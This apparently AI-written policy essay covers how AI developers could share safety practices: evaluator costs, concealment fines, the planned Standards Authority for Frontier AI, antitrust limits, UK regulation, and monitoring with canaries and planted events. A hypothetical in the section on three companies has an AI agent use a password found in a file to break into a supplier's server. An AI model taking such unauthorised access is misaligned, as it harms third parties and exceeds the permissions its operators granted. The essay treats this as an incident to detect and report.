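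Shared evaluators would spare small companies from hiring their own, but one badly configured test could then affect every client, as happened at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Subsidised testing would remove most of the remaining cost, but if taxpayers fund it, they may reasonably ask why they are paying for the safety of a company worth $1 billion. A loan repaid once the company's revenue passes a certain level might be fairer.

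A powerful developer can usually afford the work but may be able to influence the result. Outside verification partly addresses that influence. In December, six companies (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia) told the White House they would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the White House statement. The pledge covers no mid-sized or small developer, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest as any other evaluator.

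Smaller developers have shown some willingness to accept outside tests too. Ten companies, including Mistral and Cohere as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed in a declaration called the Paris call to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody had explained how to enforce the declaration.

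Publication rights like Apollo's make it harder for companies to accept an audit and then suppress the findings. But they will also make some companies less open with evaluators, who may therefore learn less.

When companies write the rules together, it matters how votes are allocated. If 12 developers formed a standards body with votes in proportion to funding, the three richest would probably control it. With one vote each, the other nine could pass rules that burden only the top three, or block any rule that costs the nine money. Requiring a majority among both large and small members would stop either group from passing rules alone, but it could produce deadlock, so the body would need independent members who can settle disputes.

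Penalties have to make hiding an incident more expensive than reporting it. Suppose disclosure would cost a company $20 million in lost business, and a hidden incident has a 10% chance of coming out. Hiding it would then cost $2 million on average. A fine for concealment would have to exceed $180 million to make reporting cheaper, far above California's maximum of $1 million. If outsiders discovered 40% of hidden incidents, a fine of just over $30 million would be enough. Better detection can therefore make a much smaller fine sufficient, and a smaller fine is less likely to bankrupt a small company that made an honest mistake.

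### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write common rules through a new body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed something similar in July, and OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on SAFA, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

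The most detailed account of SAFA is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of a report in The Information. SAFA would support outside tests before a model's launch, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US government's institute already does, but some members of the group think the institute lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests.

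Membership was also undecided. The group didn't expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, measured against a benchmark SAFA would set. Hassabis wrote that SAFA would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to pay for skilled staff and computing power.

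The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order did not get enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 gives a compatible account, blaming public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

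Reports also give different impressions of how far SAFA has got. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, though the headline could suggest that it already exists. The White House's December statement, as quoted by Sputnik, commits all three companies to outside auditors but doesn't mention SAFA, which had probably not launched by then.

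The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers and is only partly run by the industry. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong, a government regulator approves FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine or expel its members. Its board includes people from outside the industry and reserves seats for small, medium and large firms. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers were still unspecified. Without compulsory membership or government backing, SAFA would resemble Responsible Care more than FINRA.

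Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, raised a different objection, accusing the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect. 李 reports a similar worry within the industry that SAFA could make it harder for competitors, especially developers of open models, to help set standards.

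There is a good case for letting the leading developers start. They understand their own models best, they can pay, and governments have been slow. Leaving smaller developers out of the first round also spares them the early costs. But the smaller developers could later have to follow rules they had no part in writing, and companies rarely volunteer to reopen rules that suit them.

Good intentions among leaders wouldn't remove this risk, because people tend to write rules that fit their own way of working. For example, a rule that developers must log every use of a model would seem natural to OpenAI but would effectively ban open weights. A rule that developers must test how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards addresses much of the same danger, and an open-weight developer could pass or fail it on the evidence. Before adopting a rule, SAFA could ask developers outside the founding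 group to propose another way to achieve the same level of safety, and have independent experts judge whether it works. This would delay the rules by some months, which is a drawback if models are improving quickly.

SAFA would also need to avoid conflicts of interest among its advisers. 李 lists METR's founder, Beth Barnes, among possible scientific advisers, though organisers had not formally approached everyone on the list. If SAFA certifies auditors, anyone who runs an evaluation organisation should have no say in certifying it or its competitors.

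### What US competition authorities allow

Rival companies that write rules together risk breaking competition law. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies went further and approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the three companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety.

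The authorities have been sceptical of an exemption but open to cooperation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for coordination on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

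Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a precedent from 2014, when the two US antitrust authorities said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to cause problems. Companies could share the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, rather than prices, costs, customers or strategic plans. The Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance. Companies can also use the department's business-review process to ask whether it would object to a specific plan.

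This is fairly encouraging for incident logs, shared tests and warnings about jailbreaks, which closely resemble the exchanges of 2014. It is less encouraging for joint decisions about when to release a model or how fast to develop one, which Mondaq says the 2014 statement does not necessarily cover. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors in November whether a coordinated slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

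A shared practice can avoid most of the difficulty by leaving release decisions to each company. SAFA might publish a test and say what score indicates danger, and each developer would decide how to respond to its own result. A careless developer could then ignore a bad score unless the government steps in. Mondaq also advises companies to consider whether a collaboration could exclude competitors, so letting smaller developers into SAFA on fair terms would also help its founders legally.

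### Two British approaches

By the end of 2026, Britain had two competing answers to whether government should force companies to adopt safety practices. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published one in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). AISI argued that AI had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that some dangers appear while a model is still in development. It offered to work with developers on better practices, which might later inform formal standards, and said it was not seeking to impose requirements.

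In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went much further. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of mandatory incident reports and of legal powers to access models or halt a release. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the bill would create a regulator separate from UK AISI that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, and block or suspend a model. UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable.

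Recent events support the committee's view that goodwill is not enough. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI can't compel a company to share a model. Fladgate reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release, a first for a major model. The Trump administration had also blocked testing bodies outside the US from using frontier models, although UK AISI has since resumed its tests (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

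A British law could not fully solve this because, as the committee notes, most of the leading developers are in the US and China, beyond Britain's reach. A regulator could keep an untested model off the British market, but an American company might accept losing that market, and people could still download an open model. The voluntary approach also lets developers adjust best practice as they learn, whereas Parliament may take years to correct a bad definition in a law.

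The two approaches would also affect companies differently. Anthropic can decline a voluntary test without much damage to its business, while a start-up might need the approval to win customers. The committee's proposed duties depend on whether a system is high-risk, so a small company could face them in full. Open-weight developers would probably have to adjust the most, since the committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

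The government has taken something from each side. On the day UK AISI published its proposals, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses, but he left many details open. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that in December executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended the launch of King Charles's voluntary principles for AI, which are not meant to shape regulation. One principle is that developers and the companies using their models should share a "proportionate responsibility" for foreseeable harm. It is easy to agree with in general, but companies may disagree about how to divide that responsibility.

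### One practice at three companies

An incident log combined with a yearly outside test is one example of how the same core might work. The three developers below and their figures are invented. The figures are in working days per year, and a full-time employee works 220 days.

| Task | Large developer (5,000 staff) | Open-weight developer (300 staff) | Start-up (25 staff) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the log | 120 | 50 | 20 |
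| Sorting alerts, at 10 minutes each | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Writing reports, at 3 days each | 180 | 30 | 6 |
| Investigating serious incidents, at 30 days each | 300 | 60 | 15 |
| Helping the outside evaluator | 400 | 90 | 40 |
| Total days | 2,000 | 330 | 91 |
| Full-time staff needed | 9.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Share of workforce | 0.18% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The start-up does less than a twentieth of the large developer's work, but it uses about nine times as large a share of its workforce. A ready-made log could save it 12 days, shared investigators could save 10, and an evaluator who brings the whole test set-up could save 20. Its total would then fall to 49 days, or 0.9% of its workforce, which is still five times the large developer's share.

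All three companies use the same definition of an incident, open an entry on the day they detect one, and send a first report to the shared body within 72 hours. None may choose its evaluator alone. The other parts of the practice differ between companies.

| | Large developer | Open-weight developer | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular duties | Include internal models and agents in the log and the test | Run a public channel for reports, and complete the test before publishing weights | Use a short form, and take a screening test first |
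| Protections | Can remove trade secrets from published findings | Reports about modified copies don't count as its own incidents | Pays little for the test, and no fine for a late first report made in good faith |
| Likeliest failure | Managers classify serious events as minor | It never hears about misuse of its model | Nobody has time to look for incidents |

Suppose an agent built on each company's model finds a password in a file and uses it to enter a supplier's server. At the large developer, an automatic monitor notices within minutes. The risk is that a manager then decides the agent only looked around briefly and marks the event as insignificant. The shared body could catch this by rereading a random sample of the entries the company dismissed, though it would need staff who understand the company's systems.

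The open-weight developer's model is running on a customer's computer, so the developer learns of the break-in only if the customer or the supplier reports it. It can't switch that copy off, though it can warn other users and try to make its next model more cautious. When the outside test happens therefore matters more than how often. If the test happens every January and the company publishes new weights in December, evaluators will find any dangerous flaw a month too late. Testing before publication solves this, but may delay the release by several weeks in a market where rivals release models every month.

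At the start-up, the one engineer who reads the agents' records is busy with a launch and doesn't see the entry showing the break-in for two weeks. She reports it the day after she sees it, which meets the deadline because the 72 hours began when she noticed the break-in. This rule can reward a company for not looking, but counting from the incident itself would punish honest companies for events they could not have seen. The shared body would do better to keep counting from detection and check separately how well each company detects incidents.

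### Signs of early failure

The best early check would be for the shared body, rather than the company, to plant events in the company's logs without telling the staff who watch for alerts. It could also set out *canaries*, which are decoys, such as a fake password, that no agent should touch. The US agencies' guidance suggests canaries, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

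A few planted events can't give a precise detection rate for a single small company. If the start-up caught four out of ten, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. But if 20 small companies caught 80 out of 200, the rate for the group would be about 40%, give or take 7 percentage points. The body could then tell whether small companies as a group need more help, even though it couldn't rank individual companies.

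Other figures would reveal different kinds of failure:

- If outsiders discover a growing share of incidents before the developer does, its monitoring is getting worse or it is hiding more.
- If near misses almost disappear from a log while the company runs more agents, staff have probably stopped recording them.
- If evaluators keep finding last year's flaws, the company is writing reports without repairing anything.
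- If small companies leave, or wait months for a pooled evaluator, the practice is becoming one for large companies only.
- If a standards body's smaller members keep losing votes on the rules that cost them most, Gomez's objection deserves more weight.

Before they start, the participants should agree on what result would make them change the practice. They might decide, for example, that if small companies still catch fewer than half of the planted events after a year, the shared body will monitor those companies' agents for them. Large members would have to pay for most of this monitoring, and they are more likely to agree to it before they know how much it will cost.
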